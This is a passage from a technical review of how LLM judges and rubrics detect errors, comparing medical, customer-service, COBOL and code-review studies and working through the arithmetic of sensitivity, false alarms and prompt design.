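2. Two other models decided which of 13 error types could occur in the answer, such as a wrong dose or an invented study.
3. A further model introduced one such error and left the rest of the answer as it was. It worked without reference to the rubric.
4. A program and another model checked the edit.
5. The benchmark's usual grader scored the original and the altered answer separately, one criterion at a time.

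Twelve clinicians and medical students reviewed 117 of the HealthBench pairs, with two reviewers per pair. In 80% of the reviews, they said the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

| Benchmark | Pairs | Original scored higher | Tie | Altered answer scored higher | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
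| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

Ties were the most common result on all three benchmarks. Almost every tie here means that no criterion changed between met and unmet, unlike ties on a 1-to-10 scale.

Some of the wins are also due to chance. The altered answer scored higher in 11.2% of the HealthBench pairs, and when the same grader rescored the pairs, 13% had a different result. The AUROC equals 0.5 plus half the difference between the two win rates, so 0.599 means the original answer won more often by about 20 percentage points. If noise favors each answer equally often, the rubric penalized the planted error in only about one pair in five.

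Detection depended heavily on the type of error. When the altered answer told someone with urgent symptoms to wait, the original scored higin 73% of HealthBench pairs and lower in 4%. When the altered answer gave a wrong numerical threshold, such as the blood pressure at which to act, the original scored higher in 16% and lower in 12%. Yet all the reviewers who saw threshold or dose errors agreed that these errors could affect the patient's care.

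Part of the explanation is that the criteria did not cover most of the errors. Three models labelled whether any of a question's criteria concerned the content that the error changed, and for 66% of the planted errors, none did. The share of errors without a relevant criterion was 24% for understated urgency, 72% for wrong doses, 88% for wrong thresholds and 95% for invented evidence. A doctor writing a rubric can foresee that a question about chest pain calls for advice on emergency care, but covering every threshold error would mean listing every number that an answer might get wrong.

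A relevant criterion improved error detection but did not guarantee it. Taken one at a time, relevant criteria had an AUROC of 0.609, compared with 0.541 for the generic criteria that HealthBench shares across questions and 0.508 for unrelated ones. For wrong doses, relevant criteria had an AUROC of 0.616, while generic criteria were close to chance at 0.511.

Longer rubrics produced fewer ties but were not better at telling the answers apart, because they often scored the worse answer higher. When HealthBench rubrics had 2 to 6 criteria, the original answer scored higher in 88% of the pairs that did not tie. With 16 or more criteria, it scored higher in only 68%.

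The results also depended on the grader. HealthBench and LiveMedBench were graded by GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025. Using Gemini 3.1 Pro instead, on a similar set of HealthBench pairs, raised the AUROC from 0.608 to 0.656, although ties were still the most common result. For answers that added an unsupported diagnosis, the AUROC rose from 0.512 to 0.780. GPT-4.1 had therefore missed some errors that a better judge could find with the same criteria.

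These results come from answers with one planted error each, and nobody checked whether the original answers were free of mistakes. The mix of error types depends on what the researchers could plant, so 66% does not estimate the share of real errors that the rubrics fail to cover.

### Adding criteria for the planted errors

If missing criteria are the problem, adding them should help. Farrow and colleagues wrote one criterion for each of the 13 error types, mostly by copying its definition, and had GPT-4.1 apply them to the HealthBench answers. The table shows how often an error triggered its own criterion and how often it triggered at least one of the others. The last column leaves out a criterion about failing to ask for information, which flagged about 45% of the original answers, while each of the remaining criteria flagged fewer than 2%.

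| Planted error | Flagged by its own criterion | Flagged by another criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Invented evidence | 90.6% | 13.1% |
| Exaggerated urgency | 86.4% | 57.3% |
| Wrong treatment | 61.8% | 72.5% |
| Missed contraindication | 56.8% | 68.2% |
| Understated urgency | 43.6% | 38.2% |
| Wrong dose | 30.8% | 22.6% |
| Wrong threshold | 16.7% | 3.9% |
| Omitted step | 2.2% | 5.8% |

Naming the error type was not enough for doses and thresholds, because the judge still had to know the right number. It barely helped with omissions. HealthBench's own rubrics did better on omissions: the original answer scored higher in 34% of pairs and lower in 11%, probably because physicians had listed particular steps that an answer should include.

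The result for invented evidence overstates the judge's ability to detect fabrication, because the judge was apparently objecting to unfamiliar citations whether or not the studies existed. When the researchers replaced the invented studies in 30 altered answers with real ones published after 2024, the judge still called the evidence fabricated in 29. It did the same for 8 of 10 answers that cited older real studies.

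The last column shows what might have happened if the evaluator had forgotten a criterion. The grader assesses each criterion separately, so removing one should not change its verdicts on the others. Without the criterion for wrong treatments, the others would still have flagged 72.5% of those errors, but they would have flagged only 3.9% of threshold errors without the criterion for thresholds. An unanticipated error is therefore much easier to catch if it resembles an anticipated one.

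### Checking claims against search results

Retrieval-based claim checking looks for evidence about every claim in an output, so nobody has to predict the error. Farrow and colleagues tried a simplified version of SAFE, a method from Google DeepMind. In their version, GPT-4.1 splits an answer into claims, about 32 on average, turns each into a Google search, and judges whether the results support it. If an answer recommends 2,000 mg of paracetamol for a mild headache, for example, the dose is one of the claims it checks.

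The claim-checking method was tested on 380 HealthBench pairs in which the rubric had given both answers the same score. The test excluded omissions, since a missing step leaves no claim to check. The planted error appeared among the claims in 88.7% of cases, and the checker flagged it in 87.5% of those. Overall, the method caught about 78% of the errors that the rubrics had missed, using the same model that had graded the answers.

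However, it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original responses. Nobody verified these claims, so some of the flags may be correct. The figure seems to count only flags on the one claim in each response that was later altered to plant an error. If so, the share of original responses with a flag on any of their 32 or so claims could be higher.

The check was most useful for invented evidence, where it flagged every planted error but also 54% of the originals. For wrong thresholds, it caught 61% of the errors but flagged 53% of the originals, so a flag was weak evidence that the number was wrong. Better sources might help. The researchers considered MedScore, a more thorough method, but it split each answer into about 170 claims, and checking them all would have cost too much.

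Claim checking also misses some errors, even with perfect sources. It would not catch the leak of Dana's salary in the meeting summary, because the notes support what the summary says about it.

### Errors filed under "brand voice"

A company's logs can show what happens when a judge notices an error it has no category for. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders by chat. A program simulated customers of a Singapore coffee brand to produce the test conversations. A judge passed or failed each conversation on three qualities: understanding the customer's intent, keeping to the brand's voice, and personalisation. It could also write a note about a suspected bug.

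Human reviewers read the full transcripts and recorded a failure pattern only if it recurred. They confirmed 30 patterns, half of which had no category in the judge's rubric.

| Kind of failure | Patterns | Category in the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of the cart and the conversation | 8 | None |
| Knowledge and use of tools | 8 | Partly covered by intent |
| Brand voice | 7 | Brand voice |
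| Rules on confirming orders and budgets | 3 | None |
| Recovering when a conversation goes off course | 2 | None |
| Safety, such as allergies | 2 | None |

In one conversation, a customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. The agent should deal with the dairy products before placing the order. The judge listed the problem under brand voice.

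The judge wrote bug notes on 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described problems with the cart or with confirming an order, and the judge filed 113 of those 114 under brand voice. A developer looking at the category totals would have concluded that the agent had a tone problem.

None of the notes affected the release gate, the automatic check that decides whether a conversation passes. The gate does not use the judge's scores or notes, and fails a conversation only if the agent crashes, does not reply or breaks a fixed rule. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the gate failed 121, all because the agent had not replied.

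The paper's title refers to what the whole system caught. In one batch, the gate caught two of nine failure patterns, and in another it caught none of 23 confirmed defects. A better judge would not have changed that zero, which does not measure what the judge detected. A statistical correction would also have no catches to work from.

The judge wrote notes on 57% of conversations, and Zhang, Wang and Lei conclude that it often detects the defects. The notes support this only partly, because the researchers sorted them by keyword and did not check whether each described a real problem. Two people independently labelled a sample of 80 conversations, and one found defects in 15 (19%) and the other in 9 (11%). Many of the notes may therefore be false alarms, although the two people probably missed some defects as well.

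They also argue that the judge misses errors that develop over several turns, because it focuses on the latest reply. That is hard to reconcile with 114 notes about carts and confirmations, most of which describe errors of this kind.

They recommend adding the missing categories and connecting them to the gate, but have not tested either change. They expect that adding categories alone would improve the labels more than it would improve the detection of errors that span several turns. To detect those errors, they suggest showing the judge how the cart and other records changed during the conversation.

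### What hints may displace

The ordering study shows how a judge's observations can get lost, but not whether naming some errors makes the judge notice fewer of the others. *Beyond Blind Spots* (Fandina, Farchi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring this. It comes from IBM, where judges assess generated code in COBOL, an old language still common in business systems. Experts studied the errors that the judges kept missing, such as using a file before opening it, and built a checker that detects more than 30 kinds of error by matching patterns in the code. The checker's findings then go into the judge's prompt as hints. A hint tells the judge more than a criterion does, because it reports an error already found in that particular program.

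The researchers tested four judges on 100 new programs with several planted errors each. Depending on the model, the judges covered about 45% to 63% of the known issues without hints and 48% to 74% with them. Most of the gain came from issues that only the checker had found, so the judges were partly repeating the hints in the prompt.

These percentages also depend on how the researchers counted the known issues. They did not know the true total, so they counted every issue that either the checker or the unhinted judge reported. That count omits errors that both missed and includes the judge's false alarms.

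To see what the hinted judges had missed, they then turned each unhinted judge's explanation into a list of issues and had a model search for the same issues in the hinted judge's explanation. The hinted judges reproduced only about 45% to 70% of them.

Coverage can rise despite a loss like this. Suppose an unhinted judge finds 60 of 100 known issues and the checker supplies the other 40. If the hinted judge finds only 40 of the original 60 and confirms 36 of the checker's 40, it reports 76 issues. That is 16 more than the unhinted judge reported, but it leaves out 20 issues that the judge had found without hints.

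Fandina and colleagues suggest that the hints drew the judges' attention away from other issues. That is plausible, but they report no control in which the judge ran a second time without hints. Judges often report different problems when rerun on the same prompt, so part of the loss may be sampling noise.

*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) indicates how large that noise can be. Models searched the same JavaScript code for security flaws five times under identical conditions. Of 161 distinct findings that matched nothing on a reference list, half appeared in only one run and 14% in all five. These counts imply that a second run would repeat only about 54% of the unmatched findings from the first, a rate within the range that Fandina and colleagues attribute to hints.

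Findings that matched the list were much more stable, and 85% of them appeared in every run. For both kinds together, a second run would repeat more than 80%. The COBOL judges could be anywhere between these figures. If the hinted judge reproduced 67% of a judge's findings and an unhinted rerun reproduced 80%, the hints would account for a loss of 13 percentage points, but they would account for none if the rerun also reproduced 67%.

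*Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), a study of judges that compare chatbot answers, uses a control that measures how often verdicts change when the same judge runs again. It counts only disagreement beyond that rate as an effect of a new judge design.

### When the task-specific prompt finds more errors

Whether a task-specific prompt finds more errors overall than a general prompt depends on the share *a* of errors that its criteria anticipate. The task-specific prompt has sensitivity *s* on anticipated errors and *u* on unanticipated ones. The general prompt has sensitivities *g₁* and *g₂* on the same two groups.

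The task-specific prompt finds a share *as* + (1 − *a*)*u* of all errors, and the general prompt finds *ag₁* + (1 − *a*)*g₂*. The task-specific prompt therefore finds more when

*a*(*s* − *g₁*) > (1 − *a*)(*g₂* − *u*)

The left side is what the evaluator gains on anticipated errors, and the right side is what they lose on unanticipated ones. If the task-specific prompt is better on the first group and worse on the second, the two prompts find equally many errors when

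*a* = (*g₂* − *u*) / ((*s* − *g₁*) + (*g₂* − *u*))

Take the invented values *s* = 0.8, *u* = 0.1, *g₁* = 0.5 and *g₂* = 0.4. The gain and the loss are both 0.3, so the break-even share is 0.3/0.6, or 50%. For 100 errors, the two prompts would find:

| Anticipated errors | Task-specific prompt | General prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 56 + 3 = 59 | 35 + 12 = 47 |
| 50 | 40 + 5 = 45 | 25 + 20 = 45 |
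| 30 | 24 + 7 = 31 | 15 + 28 = 43 |

The break-even share depends on the sensitivities. If the task-specific prompt also catches many errors similar to those its criteria name, so that *u* is 0.3 instead of 0.1, the share falls to 25%. If *u* is at least as high as *g₂*, the task-specific prompt loses nothing on unanticipated errors, so there is no trade-off. If naming an error in the criteria helps only a little, so that *s* is 0.6 instead of 0.8, the share rises to 75%.

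Neither the work on medical rubrics nor the work on COBOL hints provides measured values for all four sensitivities. Farrow and colleagues did not run a general critique prompt on their planted errors, and Fandina and colleagues could not separate the effect of hints from noise. There is fairly good evidence that *u* can be very low, at least for errors such as wrong thresholds. It is much less certain how far *g₂* exceeds *u* for the same judge and errors.

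An evaluator may also care more about some errors than others. A leaked salary could do more harm than a missing action item, even if it happens less often. The formula still works if *a* is the anticipated errors' share of total harm, provided the judge is equally good at finding mild and severe errors within each group.

The best choice of prompt can change as developers fix the errors the judge finds. Suppose 70 of every 100 errors are anticipated, and developers remove the causes of all the errors the task-specific prompt catches. That leaves 14 anticipated errors and 27 unanticipated ones, so the anticipated share falls from 70% to 34%. If each prompt's sensitivities stay the same, the general prompt now finds more of the remaining errors than the task-specific prompt does.

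## False alarms and how prompts change the judge's strictness

With a new prompt, a judge may catch more errors because it is better at telling faulty outputs from sound ones, or because it rejects more outputs of both kinds. Sensitivity rises in either case, so the evaluator also needs the false-alarm rate.

### Better discrimination or a lower threshold

Suppose a judge reads 100 faulty and 100 sound outputs, and its suspicion of each is low, medium or high.

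| Suspicion | Faulty outputs | Sound outputs |
|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 10 |
| Medium | 30 | 20 |
| Low | 20 | 70 |

With a lenient prompt, the judge might reject only the outputs it rates as very likely to be flawed, for a sensitivity of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. With a stricter prompt, it might also reject outputs it rates as moderately likely to be flawed, which raises sensitivity to 80% and the false-alarm rate to 30%. Both rates rise because the stricter prompt lowers the threshold for rejection, without making the judge any better at distinguishing flawed outputs from good ones.

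A prompt improves discrimination if it changes the suspicions themselves. For example, a question about deadlines might raise the 30 medium suspicions of faulty outputs to high and leave the suspicions of sound outputs unchanged. The judge would then catch 80% of the faulty outputs and still flag only 10% of the sound ones.

Balanced accuracy does not separate these effects. In the example, lowering the threshold alone raises it from 70% to 75%. If the judge gives scores, the evaluator can choose a cut-off for each prompt so that both prompts flag the same share of sound outputs, and then see which one catches more errors.

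A pass-or-fail judge has no cut-off to adjust, but the evaluator can at least compare a stricter prompt with random rejection. If someone rejects at random a share *r* of the outputs that the judge passed, its sensitivity *s* and false-alarm rate *f* become

*s* + *r*(1 − *s*) and *f* + *r*(1 − *f*)

Raising the false-alarm rate from 10% to 30% by random rejection requires an *r* of 22% and brings sensitivity to only 61%. The stricter prompt in the example reached 80% without giving the judge any new information. Beating random rejection is therefore only a minimum requirement, since a prompt can do it just by lowering the judge's threshold for rejection.

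### Asking for explanations and fixes

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models to judge whether Python programs did what a written description required. They used more than 700 tasks from three programming benchmarks. Each task had a correct program and a buggy one, and the judges could not run the code. The simplest prompt asked only for a yes or no answer. A longer one also asked for a short explanation, and the longest asked the judge to explain every "no" and then fix the program.

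The table shows the results for HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 tasks, with the three prompts in order of length.

| Judge | Buggy programs accepted | Correct programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.4% → 0% → 0% | 26.2% → 58.5% → 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.4% → 1.2% → 0.6% | 26.2% → 34.1% → 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.5% → 7.3% → 5.5% | 25.6% → 23.2% → 34.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.1% → 6.7% → 6.1% | 57.3% → 86.6% → 84.1% |
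| Mistral Small 3.1 | 6.7% → 14.6% → 4.9% | 35.9% → 31.1% → 48.8% |

Every judge accepted fewer buggy programs and rejected more correct ones with the longest prompt than with the simplest. GPT-4o accepted four fewer buggy programs and rejected 77 more correct ones. Claude accepted three fewer buggy programs and rejected 16 more correct ones.

Whether Claude's longest prompt is worth using depends on how common bugs are. If half the programs are buggy, it is worth using only if accepting a buggy program is more than about five times as harmful as rejecting a correct one. If 5% are buggy, accepting one has to be about 100 times as harmful.

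The judges gave only yes-or-no answers, so we cannot tell from the results whether the simplest prompt with a lower threshold would have done just as well. Asking for an explanation but not a fix also had mixed effects. Mistral became more lenient. Gemini made slightly fewer mistakes of both kinds, as we would expect if it had become better at telling buggy programs from correct ones, but it improved on only two buggy programs and four correct ones.

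The prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation, so writing the explanation could not have led a judge to reject an output. Just being asked for an explanation seems to have made most judges stricter. The longest prompt asked for more work only after a "no", which may have suggested that "no" was the expected answer.

Most rejections of correct programs cited supposed bugs. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for these rejections. In 48%, the stated reason was faulty logic, often without an input on which the program would fail. Another 14% relied on a requirement that was not in the description. Complaints about style or speed were rare. GPT-4o sometimes rejected a program even though its explanation supported accepting it.

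The researchers then used the proposed fixes to catch unnecessary rejections. A program ran the original code and the fixed version on tests, and overturned the rejection if both passed and behaved the same, or if only the original passed. On HumanEval, this reduced the average share of correct programs rejected from 55% to 16%. However, the tests included the benchmark's own, and an evaluator with such tests has little need for a judge to decide whether the code works.

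These models are old, and some of the rejections may be defensible because a description can allow more than one reading. Still, two of the better models of their time had a false-alarm rate of 26% with the simplest prompt, which is high for a code reviewer.

The order of the critique and the verdict can also change the judge's strictness. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had two small open models check medical and scientific answers against criteria. The models were more lenient when they gave the verdict before the critique. They wrongly failed fewer criteria that the answer met, but wrongly passed more that it did not meet. Giving the verdict first produced the highest accuracy in five of eight settings, where accuracy means agreement with verdicts decided by a vote among three stronger models.

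Zhang and colleagues suggest that an inaccurate critique can mislead a weak judge. If so, writing the critique first should do less harm when the judge is strong.

Evaluators sometimes make a judge stricter on purpose. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) found that the small models they used to grade research plans were too lenient, so they told the judge to list a plan's weaknesses before checking it against the rubric. This made the judge stricter and brought its grades closer to those of larger models such as Claude Sonnet 4.

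### Judges that add requirements

A judge may also reject sound outputs because it applies a stricter requirement than the one in the prompt. An earlier example was the complaint that the meeting summary should say when Tom will book the venue.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, found that even some leading models, used as judges, demanded particular wording or reasoning that the criterion did not ask for. These judges also made the opposite mistake and passed outputs that met only part of a criterion. The paper's benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 criteria, each with an output to check and a verdict from human annotators. The outputs are research reports and full records of coding agents' work.

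The models' strictness depended on the task. When checking coding agents, GPT-5.4 often treated optional steps as compulsory, while Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 was more permissive than Claude Opus 4.7. A judge with a low false-alarm rate on one task may therefore have a higher rate on another.

Peng and colleagues also tried telling the judge to pass an output only if it met the criterion explicitly and completely. On the coding records, this raised Qwen3.5-27B's balanced accuracy by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2, probably because Qwen had been too lenient and Kimi had not. The test used about 170 coding criteria, and the agents had failed only about 30 of them, so a few verdicts could account for much of either change.

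### Telling the judge how many errors to expect

If a prompt says how many errors an output contains, the judge may adjust its list to match. Yang (2026) tested this in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, using six models and 123 four-sentence passages from essays. An annotator had marked three to seven language errors in each passage. One prompt asked only whether the text had errors. Others gave an exact number of errors, which was correct, two too high or two too low.

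The high error count stated in the prompt was four more than the low one. With the high count, the two GPT models and two Claude models reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors on average, so they followed the prompt almost completely. The two Gemini models reported only 0.1 to 0.2 more, but they reported too few errors regardless of the prompt, so their stability does not make them better judges.

In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one when the prompt didn't give the number of errors. When the prompt gave the number as six, GPT-4o repeated that correction and added five false ones, four of them for nonexistent spaces before punctuation.

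Even telling the models the true number of errors did little to help them find the right ones. Yang used two scores from 0 to 1. The first, Count-F1, compares only the number of errors reported with the true number, so a judge that reports five errors in a passage containing five gets a 1 even if every report is wrong. The second compares the judge's corrections with the annotators' and weights precision more heavily than sensitivity. On 83 passages that the models corrected in full, stating the true number raised Count-F1 by an average of 0.22 but the correction score by only 0.04.

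Stating too low a number of errors in the prompt improved some judges' precision-weighted scores. On all 123 passages, with looser error matching, GPT-5.4 scored 0.20 without a number, 0.17 with the high number and 0.28 with the low one. Without a number, it had reported about seven too many errors per passage, so the low number probably acted as a threshold that led it to drop some of its weaker complaints.

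Saying only that the text contained errors had a much smaller effect, adding less than one reported error per passage for every model. So an evaluator can probably ask a judge to find errors without distorting the results much, but should not say how many there are. Asking for "the three worst problems" might also push the judge towards reporting three, although Yang did not test this kind of request.

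### One rule at a time or 57 at once

An evaluator with a long rubric can put all of it in one prompt or check each criterion in a separate call. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* that this choice changes the verdicts. They used 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave. Six judges looked for violations in 500 conversations between people and AI models, checking each rule separately and all 57 together.

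In one conversation, a parent asks whether it is safe to give a 10-year-old melatonin for sleep. The AI replies that melatonin is generally considered safe for short-term use and that it would probably try melatonin for a few weeks. One of the judge's 57 rules forbids regulated advice, such as medical advice. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged the reply as a violation when it was given only this rule, but reported no violations when it was given all 57. Liao and colleagues show that its reasoning in the second case did mention "maybe a minor concern" about a missing safety disclaimer.

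The violation rate differed significantly between the two settings for 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the judge. In almost all of these cases, the judge was more lenient when given the full set.

The judges' verdicts on individual rules had changed, and the judges were not simply bad at combining them. When they had to write a verdict on every rule before giving an overall one, the overall verdict almost always followed from the list.

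Liao and colleagues also measured how often the judge's overall verdict differed from the one implied by its separate checks, where any violation fails the reply. With two randomly chosen rules, the verdicts differed in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations, depending on the judge. With all 57 rules, they differed in 40% to 80%.

This increase could occur even if the judge became no more lenient about each rule as the set grew, because more rules mean more chances for at least one separate check to find a violation. If two rules together produce a disagreement 10% of the time, and every rule contributes equally and independently, 57 rules would produce a disagreement about 95% of the time. The rule-by-rule comparison is better evidence of leniency because it does not add up results across rules.

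It is also unclear which verdicts are right, because nobody labelled the conversations with correct ones. Some of the largest changes were on rules such as "Be creative" and "Be warm". A judge that sees only one of these rules may condemn a good plain answer, and seeing the other rules may correct that. But the judges also became more lenient about rules that the Model Spec ranks highest, including one about preventing imminent harm. An evaluator who regards a rule as absolute would not want a judge to apply it less strictly because it saw other rules.

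Making the judge write a verdict on every rule, rather than just asking for an overall verdict, reduced disagreement for three judges but increased it for two, including Claude Haiku 5.5. Training worked better. After Liao and colleagues trained Gemma 4 31B to make its overall verdicts match its separate ones, disagreement fell from 71% to 38%. This made the judge more consistent but not necessarily more accurate, since they could equally have trained the separate verdicts to match the overall ones.

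Rewriting the rules to state priorities and exceptions also helped. Two revised versions removed the disagreement in about a fifth of the conversations and introduced it in 4%. Rewriting is probably the more useful remedy for someone who cannot train the judge.

### Smaller batches

Most rubrics have far fewer than 57 criteria, but smaller batches can also affect accuracy. Peng and colleagues tested this on RuVerBench, which includes human verdicts to measure accuracy against. Batching made little difference on research reports, which average about 7,000 tokens (words or parts of words). On coding records, which average about 49,000, all six judges did worse once a call contained four or five criteria, often by 10 points or more. The size of the loss is uncertain because they used the same small sample as for the strict instruction.

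A long record probably makes batching harder because the evidence for each criterion may be in a different place. The two short lists in the meeting example would not cause this problem.

Zhang and colleagues, who also tested critique order, compared checking each criterion separately with checking the whole rubric in a single call. The single call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. It consistently made the smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B, more lenient, especially on criteria early and in the middle of the rubric. GPT-OSS-20B changed much less. A current frontier model may lose even less accuracy on short answers, but the RuVerBench results are a reason to test it on long ones.

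### How false alarms add up

Separate checks may be more accurate on each criterion and still produce a worse verdict on the whole output. If an output fails whenever it fails any one criterion, every check is another chance to reject a sound output. With *k* independent checks, each with a false-alarm rate *f*, the share of sound outputs flagged at least once is

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>

For 20 criteria with a false-alarm rate of 3% each, this is 1 − 0.97<sup>20</sup>, or about 46%.

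| Criteria | 1% false alarms each | 3% false alarms each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 14% |
| 10 | 10% | 26% |
| 20 | 18% | 46% |
| 57 | 44% | 82% |

An evaluator running 20 independent checks would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.26% on each to keep the overall rate at 5%. Confirming a rate that low requires testing many sound outputs.

Real checks are not independent, because they concern the same output and usually use the same judge. If the judge misreads one sentence, it may fail the output on several criteria. Criteria also overlap, so a judge that wrongly thinks a deadline is missing could fail a summary for both completeness and accuracy. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, warn that even different models can agree for the same wrong reason because they share training data and biases. When one model checks 20 criteria, every check is subject to the same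 biases.

False alarms affect fewer outputs when they occur together. Suppose 10% of sound outputs are confusing and have a 21% chance of a false alarm on each criterion, while the rest have a 1% chance. The average is still 3%, but 20 criteria now flag only about 26% of sound outputs, instead of the 46% expected if false alarms were independent. The share would be 3% if all the false alarms fell on the same outputs, and 60% if each fell on a different output. Conflicting criteria, such as one for detail and one for brevity, can raise the share above 46%, because an output that satisfies one is more likely to fail the other.

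False-alarm rates also differ between criteria, and one of the medical criteria in the previous section had a far higher rate than the rest. Rewriting or dropping a single bad criterion may therefore reduce false alarms more than making all of them slightly more precise.

The rule for combining verdicts also sets a threshold. With 20 independent checks that each have a 3% false alarm rate, failing an output only if it fails at least two criteria, rather than one, reduces false alarms from 46% to 12%. But it also lets more faulty outputs pass. If an output breaks only one criterion and the judge notices that violation 80% of the time, the output fails 89% of the time when one failed criterion is enough, partly because of false alarms on other criteria, but only 37% of the time when two are required.

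Requiring an output to pass many checks may also help explain why judges can be much harsher than people. In the study by Goel and colleagues, the judge checked each part of a research plan against seven general guidelines, such as being specific and having no overlooked flaws. A rubric item counted as satisfied only if the judge found no violations. If the judge had an independent 10% chance of finding a violation of each guideline, an item would pass only 48% of the time.

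Machine-learning experts were more generous, and accepted an item if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly. They marked 74% of the items as satisfied in plans from the original model and 80% in plans from a trained version. Claude Sonnet 4 marked only 24% as satisfied in reference plans that another model had summarised from published papers. The experts and the judge graded different plans, and the summaries left out important details, so the figures do not show how often they disagreed about the same item. Still, the wide gap suggests that the judge would have rejected many items that the experts accepted.

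## Using general and task-specific prompts together

An evaluator can use a general prompt to find out which criteria to write, then use those criteria to check every output.

### The combined procedure

1. Run a general critique prompt on a random sample of outputs.
2. Have people check each complaint against the output and its source, and confirm or reject it.
3. Group the confirmed complaints by what went wrong.
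4. Write a criterion for each group that recurs, and for any single error too serious to let through again.
5. Test each criterion on faulty and sound outputs that nobody used to write it.
6. Run the criteria that pass this test on every output.
7. Keep running the general prompt on fresh random samples, and take the new complaints back to step 2.

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, recommend a similar order for studying records of AI agents. They start with a broad request such as "identify any errors", narrow it to particular patterns, and compare the results with human labels. They also advise reading some records that the judge did not flag, because checking only what it flagged can't reveal what it missed.

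Step 2 matters because a judge tends to repeat its mistakes. If a false complaint becomes a criterion, the judge will raise it on every output.

Step 7 matters because one sample will miss rare errors. If an error affects a share *q* of outputs and the judge notices it with probability *g*, a sample of *n* outputs will reveal it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − *qg*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Suppose 1% of meeting summaries leak something confidential and a judge using the general prompt catches 40% of the leaks. A sample of 200 summaries has a 55% chance of revealing the problem, and three such samples have a 91% chance. Larger samples don't help if the judge never notices this kind of error.

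Repeated searches may also keep turning up new rare errors indefinitely. *PROBE* (2026) describes coding agents that searched software for bugs several times. Their findings fitted a model with a stable core of bugs that most runs report and an endless pool of rare ones.

Researchers have tried most of these steps separately, but nobody seems to have measured whether the whole cycle catches more errors than other ways of spending the same money.

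### One cycle for the meeting summaries

Suppose a company produces 10,000 meeting summaries a month and runs the general prompt on 200 of them. The judge flags 90 possible problems, and reviewers confirm 40.

| Confirmed problem | Complaints | Covered by the three questions? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing action item | 18 | Yes |
| Wrong owner or deadline | 11 | Yes |
| Restricted information sent too widely | 3 | No |
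| Various problems that occurred once | 8 | Some |

Dana's salary is one of the three leaks. The evaluator might first write, "Does the summary leave out confidential information?" That would fail a summary meant only for managers, who are allowed to see the salary. A better question is:

> 4. According to the notes, is everyone who will receive the summary allowed to see everything in it?

The answer is no for the summary that includes Dana's salary, so that summary would now fail even if it included Priya's task. The evaluator also has to change question 1 so that it does not require action items the readers are not allowed to see.

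A model can draft the new criterion. *RubricArmor* includes a prompt for this, which contains the task, the current criteria, the flawed answer and the confirmed defect. The prompt also includes an instruction not to add requirements that the task does not support. That instruction might have prevented the mistake in the first version of question 4.

The evaluator then tests the question on new summaries. Some should leak restricted facts, some should correctly omit them, and some should include them but go only to managers. The managers' summaries show whether the judge flags anything marked confidential, regardless of who will read it.

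Tkachenko and colleagues automate part of this test by applying each criterion to responses from a stronger and a weaker model. They drop the criterion if the weaker model's pass rate is more than 10 percentage points above the stronger model's. This removes criteria that reward the wrong thing, but it would not remove a criterion that wrongly fails both models equally often.

The 200 general critiques add only 2% to the 10,000 calls needed to apply the criteria to every summary. The reviewers' time probably costs more than these extra calls. At two minutes per complaint, reviewers need three hours to read 90 complaints. A general critique of every summary would produce about 4,500 complaints, which would take 150 hours to read.

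### Grouping complaints into issues

A person can sort 40 complaints by hand. For larger numbers, *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues, 2026) uses models to do the sorting. For each faulty output, a model explains the most important problem in its own words, without a preset list of problems. The model then goes through the explanations one at a time and either adds each to an existing group or creates a new group with a name and short description. This produces a list of issues with a count for each.

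To test the models' explanations, the researchers wrote their own for 297 outputs from 12 datasets, and another model judged whether the two versions matched. GPT-4o's explanations matched in 66% of cases, and a very small Qwen model's matched in 31%.

The grouping was less reliable. The researchers measured it with the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 when two groupings agree no more than chance and 1 when they are identical. GPT-4o scored 0.73 on artificial explanations with known groups but only 0.14 on the real outputs. Part of the gap may come from errors in the explanations it was grouping, and two people might also group the same problems differently. Still, the counts can mislead. In one dataset, where models had to rewrite toxic sentences politely, the human annotator counted six refusals and GPT-4o's report listed two.

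Chirkova and colleagues also tried giving GPT-4o all the explanations in one prompt. The single prompt worked about as well on small datasets, but its score on artificial data fell from 1 to 0.05 as the number of explanations rose from 100 to 1,000.

Even imperfect reports can be useful. The researchers used them to revise simple systems for three tasks, and accuracy on questions about dates rose from 4% to 62%. The most common issue in the first report on that task was a scoring fault that marked 29 correct answers wrong because they gave the date as well as the letter of the right option. An evaluator who asked only about reasoning errors might have missed it.

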